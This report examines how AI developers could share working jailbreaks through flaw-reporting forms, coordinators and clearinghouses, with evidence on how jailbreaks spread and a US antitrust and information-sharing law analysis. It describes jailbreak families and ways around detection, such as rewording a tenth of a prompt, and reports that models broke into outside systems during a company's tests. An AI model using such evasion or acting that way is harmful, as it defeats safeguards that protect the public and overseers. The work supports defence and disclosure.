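The point about long-term training is weaker, because a developer can update a classifier within days of a good report, without retraining the model. Google may still worry about volume, since a paid programme would attract thousands of trivial jailbreaks that someone has to read. OpenAI and Anthropic limit such submissions by accepting only selected researchers and reserving their top rewards for universal jailbreaks.

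### FLARE-AI: one form for many recipients

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, so a researcher could write one report and send it to everyone affected. They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems from developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents.

The 12 reporting systems had little in common. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way. Someone who filed the same flaw with all 12 would have to complete at least 107 fields, assuming every system accepted it. Few people would need to use all 12, but *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

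Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum. Some were security researchers who used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. Researchers wanted a short form, while the people who would receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. Several recipients said they needed to know whether the researcher had published the flaw or was about to, which only two of the existing forms asked.

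FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such material can be a crime, a "yes" to the last question ends the normal process and directs the user to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which further questions appear. A researcher can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are required.

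The software then produces a report that other organisations' systems can read automatically. It suggests recipients based on the models the researcher named, and the researcher chooses which of them receive the report. FLARE-AI doesn't keep central copies of reports by default, so an attacker who broke into it would not find a store of unfixed jailbreaks.

The suggested recipients can include both developers and public incident databases. This is useful for reporting a chatbot that gives biased answers, but the researcher with the biological weapons jailbreak would need to remove the databases from the list, or at least leave out the prompt. A safer default for such cases would be to send the full report only to developers and a trusted coordinator, and a short description to everyone else.

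When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July, it was a working demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Researchers could download their reports and send them to other developers themselves. This saves them from writing the same report several times, but it doesn't ensure that a developer such as SpaceXAI will reply. Longpre and colleagues leave testing whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up fixes to future work, so its benefits are reasonable to expect but mostly untested.

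### From reporting to coordination

The idea behind FLARE-AI goes back to a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, which led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors from 24 organisations. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would use a standard report that includes how often a prompt produces the bad result. Developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the affected companies, set a publication date and handle requests for more time.

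FLARE-AI provides the standard report and handles some of the delivery. It relies on others, including the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, to decide how long a flaw should stay secret and to press slow companies for a fix. CERT/CC has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It practises coordinated disclosure, in which the affected vendors learn of a flaw privately and the public learns of it after a fix or an agreed period, called an embargo.

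FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to work with vendors. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. The specialists can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice about it. Deployers could learn from such a notice which version of a safeguard blocks the attack.

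Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports year-round from researchers whose identity it had verified, and grade them by a standard that all the leading developers helped write, with outside specialists checking the most serious answers. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers could share fixes through it, for example by contributing to a common dataset for training classifiers. After the embargo, the researcher would receive credit and a developer-funded reward. The clearinghouse would then publish figures on how many jailbreaks it had received, how severe they were and how long each model took to fix.

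The Center for a New American Security, SecureBio and others have made overlapping proposals. According to Carnegie Mellon University, recent federal initiatives have also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. However, a clearinghouse built around software flaws might not accept a report of a jailbreak that gets a model to give biological advice.

### What software flaws can teach

CERT/CC's experience suggests that a coordinator is most useful when the person who finds a flaw doesn't know how many vendors it affects. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found a weakness in the encryption that protected most Wi-Fi networks. In July he told the makers of the products he had tested. He then realised the problem was far more widespread and turned to CERT/CC, which notified many more vendors on 28 August. The public announcement followed on 16 October.

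OpenBSD, which had received an early warning, released its fix at the end of August, before the embargo ended, with Vanhoef's permission. He later called this a bad decision because others could have discovered the flaw by studying the fix. Part of the difficulty was that some vendors had been waiting since July while others had only just heard about the flaw.

A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would have some advantages over CERT/CC. It would usually deal with a few developers instead of a whole industry. A developer that hosts its own model can update a classifier for all its ordinary users at once. Outsiders can keep probing the new classifier, but they can't read it to find out what it blocks. An embargo could therefore be much shorter than the seven weeks most Wi-Fi vendors had.

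Deciding when to end the embargo would be harder. A software patch usually closes a flaw for everyone who installs it, but a new classifier may stop most versions of a jailbreak and miss others. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not vendors have fixed it, which puts useful pressure on slow vendors. For a biological weapons jailbreak, the clearinghouse would do better to set a fixed date for announcing that the flaw exists and which developers have fixed it, and keep the technique secret for as long as it works.

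The clearinghouse would also have to find out which developers are affected. A jailbreak of Grok may not work on Claude, and developers would soon ignore a stream of irrelevant warnings. Staff could test each jailbreak on every major model, but they would need the developers' permission and experts to judge the answers. Testing should not delay the first warning, so the clearinghouse could immediately tell all the leading developers which models the researcher had tried, then let each one report whether its own safeguards blocked the jailbreak.

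Simple notices of this kind don't require a new institution. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and described both only in general terms. Some outside testers also have rules for notifying developers. Transluce, a research organisation, treats universal jailbreaks as security flaws under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and tells developers about them before telling the public.

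However, notifying companies at the same time doesn't ensure that they will act together. In late July, the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. The break-ins were not jailbreaks, and the companies may have needed different amounts of time to investigate. Still, when companies choose their own dates, the first to publish could reveal a flaw that the others haven't fixed. A clearinghouse could prevent this only if developers agreed to its timetable before the first report arrived.

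## When does sharing a working jailbreak help attackers?

Any organisation that passes jailbreaks between developers, whether a clearinghouse or a private group, has to hold some that still work. The danger depends on whether and how they get out. If developer A shares a jailbreak with four competitors and all of them keep it secret, attackers gain nothing. If someone in the group leaks it, a few attackers may use it for months before any developer notices. If A publishes it, every attacker can read it the same day, but so can every developer that needs to fix it.

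A leaked jailbreak reaches fewer attackers than a published one but may give them more time to use it. Security researchers have measured something similar with software flaws by counting attacks before and after the flaws became public.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) counted attacks on 14 honeypots, computers set up only to record break-in attempts. The researchers picked 328 software flaws at random from a public database and looked for attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were secret during the early periods and became public later, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after disclosure.

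To allow for general trends, they compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change for flaws that were still secret. Publication added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day.

These averages are based on very little data. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked, and three periods in January 2003 account for the whole increase after publication. In the five later periods, publication made almost no difference. A second method, which compared each flaw with itself over time, estimated the effect of publication at only 0.11 attacks a day and found that patches for public flaws increased attacks. Both methods suggest that publication attracts attackers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

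The patches also seem to have helped attackers. When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came 40 days later on average, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learned about the flaws by studying the patches.

Records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software show a much larger jump after disclosure. The software logged the program files that each computer downloaded. Researchers searched the logs from 2008 to 2012 for files that exploited a flaw before it was public, and found 18 such flaws. Attackers had been using them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, but attacks using 15 of the 18 had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Some of this growth may come from counting downloads before disclosure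 and antivirus detections afterwards, but that is unlikely to explain the largest increases.

If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a leak from a private group would lead to a small amount of misuse over a long period, by attackers with good reason to keep the jailbreak secret. Publication would lead to much more misuse, mostly before developers fix the flaw.

Publication may partly bring attacks forward rather than create new ones. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks was no higher. The difference was greatest when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers knew security staff were busy. For a jailbreak, earlier attacks are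 worse even if the total stays the same, because more of them arrive before the fix.

### How quickly attackers act now

Attackers exploit new software flaws faster than they used to, although estimates of how fast differ widely. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch was released.

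VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, reports much longer delays. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. Mandiant's figure is an average, so a few flaws that attackers exploited long before a patch can pull it below zero. VulnCheck's median isn't affected this way. VulnCheck's data also include many flaws in minor products, such as website plug-ins.

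Of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data, 23.4% had been exploited on or before the day they were published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) puts the share at about 29% in 2025 and 23.6% in 2024, so there is no clear trend. For roughly a quarter of exploited flaws, then, some attackers already knew what publication would have told them. Likewise, when developer A finds a jailbreak in its own logs because a customer used it, that customer already has it, and keeping it secret only prevents other attackers from learning it.

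### Does disclosure speed up fixes?

Supporters of open disclosure reply that vendors fix flaws faster when the public knows about them, and some evidence supports this. Arora and colleagues describe earlier research in which early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, and another study in which software companies lost market value when their flaws became public. They also cite a theoretical analysis that favours giving vendors a limited time to produce a patch, as an embargo does, over permanent secrecy or instant disclosure.

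This argument is weaker for working jailbreaks. When a software flaw becomes public, users can install the patch or turn off the affected feature, but the text of a jailbreak doesn't help the possible victims of a biological weapon protect themselves. Publicity can still put pressure on a slow developer, but a clearinghouse could create most of the same pressure by publishing a notice that leaves out the technique.

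Publishing jailbreaks openly helps research. Piet and colleagues could build and test their jailbreak detector because people had posted jailbreaks on public websites. But researchers can often use old jailbreaks for this, so they don't need new ones to be published before developers have fixed them.

A developer that ignores private reports may also face a public one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some frustrated researchers will publish to get attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix. Good private channels therefore reduce the risk of publication, though they add a small risk of leaks.

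### How published jailbreaks spread

The most detailed evidence on published jailbreaks comes from the first year after ChatGPT's release. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that appeared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped those with similar wording into 131 families.

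Most jailbreaks didn't spread far. About nine in ten families of similar prompts contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average people shared them in only two places over 42 days. People shared the 11 largest families in seven places over 208 days on average. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days.

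One family of jailbreak prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. These attackers evidently saw publicity as a threat to their private jailbreak, which supports the idea that a leaked jailbreak could stay in use longer than a published one.

To find out how long jailbreaks kept working, Shen and colleagues tried prompts from the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time:

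| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

So publicly posted jailbreaks worked on the model for months, even though OpenAI could read them as easily as anyone else. The November version refused even to add one and one when the request included an old jailbreak, so OpenAI had probably begun to recognise the prompts. But the defence was easy to get around. Changing a tenth of the words raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, and three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

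The success rates overstate the danger, because the test questions included subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice. The March version answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. OpenAI also had much weaker safeguards in 2023 than it has now. *Rapid Response* has since shown that a developer can block most variants of a known jailbreak after seeing one example, so a published jailbreak should now stop working sooner at any company that looks for it.

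Some evidence suggests that defences have improved in practice. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that as newer models came out, users kept trying to jailbreak them at about the same rate, but the models gave fewer toxic answers. The jailbreaks in these conversations were not much more complex than ordinary chats. If most attackers use simple methods, a sophisticated jailbreak from a developer's private collection would give them something they are unlikely to produce themselves.

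### What a leaked jailbreak would add

Reusing a jailbreak takes less skill than reusing most software exploits. Many universal jailbreaks are templates with a space for the user's question, so people can use them without understanding why they work. A software exploit often has to match a particular version of a program, and the attacker needs to know what to do after breaking in.

However, someone who can easily get an answer may still be unable to carry out the crime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined almost 98,000 AI-related discussions from cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. Forum users often asked for free access to jailbroken models, but said very little about whether the models were useful. Beginners mostly preferred ready-made attack scripts. The researchers concluded that people had exaggerated the role of jailbroken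 models as hacking instructors, and that the safeguards on mainstream models were having some effect.

Hughes and colleagues chose to study this part of the criminal world rather than spies or serious organised crime groups, which are less likely to discuss their methods on forums. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. A leaked jailbreak might greatly help a few determined groups even if it makes little difference to most petty criminals.

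Instead of jailbreaking a closed model, attackers can also use an open model that someone has already modified to stop it refusing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that referred to a total of 61 such models. Nobody can withdraw these models, so a leaked jailbreak adds only the help that a closed model can give and they can't. This is almost nothing for a routine phishing email, but it could be a lot for finding new flaws in well-defended software.

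When a jailbreak for a hosted model leaks, the developer can update its classifiers centrally, which is an advantage over software vendors, whose users may take years to install a patch. In the Symantec data, 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 flaws were still detecting attacks when the study ended.

The advantage disappears if the developer doesn't know about the leak. A leak could therefore do the most damage to companies outside the sharing group, which would not have received the jailbreak when members did and had time to fix it.

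A leak would also affect some models much more than others. A leaked collection like the one Timm and colleagues tested would expose Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but leave the Claude and GPT models mostly unaffected, including the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely than the random ones to work in several domains, so the same leaked prompt could help both a hacker and someone trying to make a chemical weapon. A jailbreak that works on one of the strongest models is the most dangerous to leak, because it tends to work on weaker models too.

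### Ways to limit the damage

Developers can reduce the harm from a leak by sharing less, sharing later or sharing with fewer companies, but each method makes the information less useful to some developers.

| Method | What it costs in usefulness | Could someone recover the jailbreak after a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Later recipients stay exposed for longer | Yes, if the leaked record contains the prompt |
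| Redaction | Recipients have to rebuild the attack and may get it wrong | Often, if the attacker is skilled |
| Sharing a classifier | Recipients can't test which of their own safeguards fail | Not directly, but attackers can practise on the classifier |
| Sharing embeddings | More false positives, and everyone needs the same embedding model | Sometimes, especially for short prompts |
| Secure hosting | Testing is slower, and recipients have to trust the host | Yes, if someone breaks into the server |
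| Small group | Companies outside the group get no warning | Yes |

Staged release works best when the jailbreak will become public anyway. If a company tells its competitors shortly before it publishes, a leak can only give attackers the jailbreak a little early. The notices that the Frontier Model Forum arranged about Anthropic's published jailbreaks may have worked this way. The notice has to be long enough for competitors to act on, because a developer that needs a week to update its classifier gains little from one day's notice.

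Developer A can redact its report by describing the technique but leaving out the working prompt and the harmful answers. Developer B's staff might then fail to rebuild the attack and wrongly conclude that their model is safe, so A could offer to run a few tests with them.

Sharing a classifier avoids this problem, because B can use it immediately. But B doesn't learn how the attack works, and inherits whatever false positives A's training data produced. If the classifier leaks, attackers can test rewordings on their own computers until one gets through, and developers can't stop them by closing their accounts. A could keep the classifier on its own servers and let B send prompts to it, but B would then show its users' conversations to a competitor.

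Secure hosting can still reveal jailbreaks to the companies whose models are tested. Suppose a trusted organisation keeps the jailbreaks on its server, runs them against each company's model and reports only which ones worked. If a company hosts its own model, every jailbreak sent to it ends up in that company's logs. The organisation could prevent this by running a copy of the model on its own server, but few companies would hand over their most valuable model. A less ambitious option is to let a company's staff train a classifier on the organisation's server and take away only the finished classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest secure hosting for shared training data of this kind.

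A sender can also make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different version of the prompt. If a copy turned up on a forum, the sender could then tell which company it came from. An attacker could defeat this by rewriting the prompt, but it might still make recipients more careful.

The choice of which companies receive a jailbreak is harder to change later, since nobody can take it back from a company that has seen it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions no leaks among its six members, although a leak could easily go unnoticed. The Forum plans a pilot with other developers and also intends to share some tools that are "too sensitive to release publicly" with a wider set of organisations. How widely it should share depends on how much each new recipient adds to the benefits and to the risk.

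### A break-even example

Sharing a jailbreak reduces harm overall if:

harm prevented > probability of a leak × added harm from a leak

Suppose attackers are already using a jailbreak, and developer A is deciding whom to warn. The numbers here are invented. Five large developers would each prevent 100 harmful completions if they had the exact prompt. Another 15 smaller developers would each prevent 20, and 80 companies that build products on other firms' models would each prevent 2. A leak would give the prompt to many more attackers and cause 5,000 additional harmful completions.

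Each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the prompt while it still works. If these chances are independent, then for n recipients:

probability of a leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A could instead send a description of the technique. Suppose this prevents half as much harm, but a leak would add only 500 harmful completions because few attackers could turn the description into a working prompt.

| Recipients | Probability of a leak | Exact prompt: harm prevented | Exact prompt: expected harm from a leak | Exact prompt: net benefit | Description: harm prevented | Description: expected harm from a leak | Description: net benefit |
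|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 500 | 245 | 255 | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 800 | 910 | −110 | 400 | 91 | 309 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 960 | 3,170 | −2,210 | 480 | 317 | 163 |

A should send the exact prompt to the five large developers but not to all 20. Including the other 15 would prevent 300 more harmful completions but add 665 to the number expected from a leak. The description is worth sending more widely, though sending it to 100 recipients does less good than sending it to 20. A does best by sending the prompt to the five large developers and the description to the 15 smaller ones. This prevents 650 harmful completions and adds an expected 315 from a leak, for a net benefit of 335.

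The larger the group, the more careful each member has to be. With five recipients, sharing the exact prompt does more good than harm only if each has less than about a 2.1% chance of leaking it. That limit falls to 0.9% with 20 recipients and 0.2% with 100. One careless company can also make sharing harmful overall, even if the others are careful. If a sixth large developer joined the first five and had a 10% chance of leaking the prompt, the chance of a leak from the group would rise to 14.4%. It would prevent another 100 harmful completions, but the net benefit would fall from 255 to −120.

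Waiting can make it safer to share a jailbreak with more developers. Suppose the five large developers fix the jailbreak before anyone else hears about it, which reduces the added harm from a leak to 1,000 harmful completions. Sending the prompt to the 15 smaller developers would then add an expected 140 harmful completions. Immediate sharing would have let them prevent 300, so late sharing is worthwhile as long as the delay doesn't lose more than about half of that benefit.

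The result also depends on who found the jailbreak. If A's own testers found it and no attacker has it yet, sharing prevents harm only if attackers would have found it independently. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected benefit of sending the prompt to the five large developers falls from 500 to 100, well below the expected harm of 245 from a leak. Sending the description is still slightly better than sharing nothing, with a benefit of 50 and an expected harm of 25. If the jailbreak is already on a public forum, a leak adds almost no harm, and A should send the exact prompt to every developer that could use it.

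## Do antitrust, liability and privacy law allow it?

Antitrust and privacy law in the United States and Europe will usually let an AI developer send a working jailbreak to its largest competitors, provided that the record describes the technique rather than the customer who used it. The legal risk is greater if the record identifies a person or reveals the developer's business plans, or if the companies then agree on how to respond. The US law designed to protect such exchanges, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers attacks on computer systems much more clearly than requests for weapons advice. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

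### Why competition authorities watch competitors talk

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts rule a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, illegal without examining their effects. They judge most exchanges of information case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Companies can use an information exchange to stop competing without agreeing to do so. If three developers tell one another what they will charge next year, each can raise its prices knowing that the others will too. This works best in markets with few sellers, and only a few companies train the most capable models.

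Jailbreak records are much less useful for this purpose. If B learns that a prompt gets past A's classifier, it doesn't learn what A will charge, what A spends on computing or when A will release its next model. B can use the record to make a safer product, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows recipients to use it only for safety and security.

Some records do reveal business plans, though. If A reports that a jailbreak works on a model it intends to launch in September, its competitors learn the launch date. The Forum's "capabilities of concern" category is the most sensitive, since a warning that A's newest model can do something dangerous may reveal an unannounced product. A can reduce the risk by naming only released models, or by asking the Forum's staff to pass on the warning without saying whose model it concerns.

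### The agencies' guidance

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint policy statement in April 2014 saying that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They reasoned that companies share this information to protect their networks, and that it is usually technical and very different from information about prices, output or business plans. A malware signature or the address of an attacking computer is unlikely to help companies coordinate prices.

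The statement built on a letter from 2000, in which the Justice Department declined to challenge an electricity research group's plan to exchange cybersecurity information. In October 2014 the department gave a similar assurance to CyberPoint, a company building a platform for sharing reports of attacks. None of these documents addressed jailbreaks, but their reasoning applies equally to a jailbreak record that contains only technical facts.

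In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They considered the guidelines out of date and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. Two of the FTC's five commissioners objected. The agencies did not withdraw the 2014 statement.

Losing the old guidelines probably mattered less to AI developers than it might seem. The guidelines said the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members together held no more than 20% of the market. The Forum's six members almost certainly hold more than that, so they could not have relied on this protection. But they did lose a long explanation of how the agencies weigh a collaboration's benefits against its harms, and they had no replacement to consult when they signed their agreement three months later. In June 2026 Meserole was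 still asking for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law.

A developer that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, as CyberPoint did. The department then says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Its answer doesn't bind state governments, foreign authorities or private companies, and a company that wins an antitrust lawsuit can collect three times its losses.

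### Delays, bans and closed groups

Developers are more likely to break antitrust law by agreeing on how to respond to a jailbreak than by sharing it. Suppose A's record alarms all five companies, and they agree that none will release a new model until everyone has fixed the flaw. Each company could lawfully decide on its own to wait, but agreeing to wait together removes the pressure to release a better product before the others do.

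The US government brought a case of this kind against the four largest American carmakers in 1969. It accused them of using a joint research programme to hold back pollution-control equipment, partly by agreeing that none would install it before the others. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers would be delaying their products to make them safer, which is a better motive but may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful.

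Agreeing to ban a customer is risky too. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers, without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court found that this violated antitrust law, even though the exchange had legal authority to regulate its members. AI developers have no such authority over one another. If one developer tells another that an account has been writing malware, the second should therefore check its own evidence before closing the customer's account. An agreement that every member will close any account on a shared list would look much more like the exchange's order.

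The third risk is that a pool shuts out competitors. In 1945, the Supreme Court struck down Associated Press rules that let members keep rival newspapers in their own cities from joining and forbade members to sell news to outsiders. A jailbreak pool has a better reason to be selective, because a single careless member can leak a working attack to criminals. But the members should apply the same security requirements to every applicant. If they refused a competitor with good security after admitting a friendly company without it, the competitor could argue that the requirements were a pretext. The argument would be stronger if a company could not offer a safe model without the pool.

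The Forum's sharing carries the most antitrust risk when it targets distillation, because the customers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to shut out are also their competitors. Each company can enforce its own terms of service, and comparing signs of fraudulent accounts helps it do so. The companies would find it much harder to defend a joint decision about which competitors may buy access.

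### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is separate from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, though they have the same initials (Davis Wright Tremaine, *cybersecurity information sharing act expires*, 2025). The agency keeps its core powers if the Act expires.

The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, whatever other laws say. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a detection rule. The Act then removes several legal risks:

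| Concern | What the Act does |
|---|---|
| Antitrust | Companies may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another investigate or stop a threat, without violating antitrust law |
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss claims against a company for sharing or receiving indicators as the Act allows |
| Public disclosure | The government doesn't have to release shared indicators under freedom of information law |
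| Regulators | Agencies generally may not use shared indicators to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities |

Congress limited the Act's antitrust exemption by stating that nothing in the Act permits price fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. The Act would therefore not protect AI developers that agreed to delay a model or refuse a customer, even if they did so while discussing a real attack.

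Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information that isn't directly related to the threat and remove what it finds, or use software that does this. The duty covers only information that the company knows, at the time, to be about a specific person. Federal guidance gives the example of a phishing email. The sender's address and the malicious link help others recognise the attack, so the company may share them, but it should usually remove the recipients' names and addresses.

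Companies that share indicators with the government must also generally use the Department of Homeland Security's system to keep the Act's protection from lawsuits, with some exceptions, such as communications with their own regulators. The president may designate another agency to run a second system, but not the Department of Defense. If that department ran the reporting system that Emil Michael is designing, developers who used it might not be protected.

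### Three test cases

Whether the Act covers a jailbreak depends on a few definitions, most of which Congress moved to another part of the U.S. Code in 2022. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify one of several things, including "a method of defeating a security control". A jailbreak fits that phrase only if the safeguard it defeats is a security control, which means a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, or of the information on it, against unauthorised efforts to harm them.

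The U.S. Code (2020) similarly defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm a system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and anything that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

| Record that A wants to share | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | What A should remove |
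|---|---|---|
| A prompt that extracts weapons advice | Doubtful | Names and private details in the prompt |
| Traces of an intrusion into A's systems | Yes | Details of staff and customers that don't help identify the attack |
| A banned user's account details | Depends on what the user did | Everything that doesn't help identify the threat |

In the first case, a user with an ordinary account gets A's model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The classifier that should have stopped this protects people outside the company. A's computers keep working, and nobody has broken into them. A's lawyers could argue that the jailbreak compromised the system's integrity by making the model do something A had forbidden, or its confidentiality by extracting information A meant to withhold. A court might accept either argument, or it might decide that the user had only broken A's terms of service.

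The argument is stronger if the jailbreak produces malware, because A can then argue that the record describes a threat to other people's computers, which the Act was clearly meant to protect. The Act therefore covers jailbreaks for hacking better than jailbreaks for biological weapons, although the latter could do far more harm. Sharing a biological weapons jailbreak isn't illegal just because the Act may not cover it, but A can't count on the Act's automatic protection and has to rely on the ordinary antitrust rules and the reasoning in the 2014 statement.

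The second case is easy. If hackers steal an employee's password and try to copy A's model, A can share the hackers' network addresses, their malware and a description of how they got in. Banks and power companies have exchanged indicators like these under the Act for years. A would usually leave out the employee's name.

In the third case, A has banned a customer and wants to send the customer's name, email address and payment details to B. If the customer was using A's model to break into companies, some of these details may help B find the same attacker, so they could qualify as indicators. An email address that the attacker used to register several accounts probably would qualify, but the customer's home address probably wouldn't, so A would have to remove it. If the customer had only asked repeatedly about pathogens, A would have the same problem as in the first case, and the record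 would also identify a person who may be innocent. Sending B a list of everyone A has banned for any reason would be worse, because many of them pose no threat to computers and the list might count as a customer list.

Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he also wanted Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks. Distillation is a hard case because a competitor that asks millions of harmless questions may have only violated the terms of service. Developers would have a better case that the definitions apply if the competitor used fake identities or stolen access keys.

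### An expiry date that keeps moving

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025. Since then it has renewed the Act three times, each time as part of a spending bill:

| Renewal signed | New expiry date | Gap before the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | About six weeks |
| 3 February 2026 | 30 September 2026 | A few days |
| 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | None |

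The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so it also protected companies that had kept sharing during the gaps. In the latest renewal, section 2011 of Public Law 119-103, the U.S. Congress changed the September expiry date to 11 December 2026 and left the rest of the Act unchanged.

*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported in late November that the Act was still due to expire on that date. Members of both parties support a long renewal. The House put a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's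 extension. They argued that AI now finds and exploits software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster, and that companies will do so only if they have legal certainty.

The main obstacle to renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act. He wants any long renewal to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to remove speech, which has little to do with sharing threat indicators. Temporary government funding runs out on the same day as the Act, so Congress could attach another short extension to the next spending bill. That would avoid a gap, but companies would face another expiration date a few months later.

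If the Act lapses, companies may still share information, but only what they shared while it was in force keeps the Act's legal protections. Mondaq's *cybersecurity information sharing act of 2015 lapses* warns that the resulting uncertainty may discourage sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the original expiry, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is a bigger problem for AI developers, most of which have barely begun sharing, than for banks, which have years of agreements and habits to rely on. A developer considering its first exchange has to ask its lawyers whether the protections will soon lapse.

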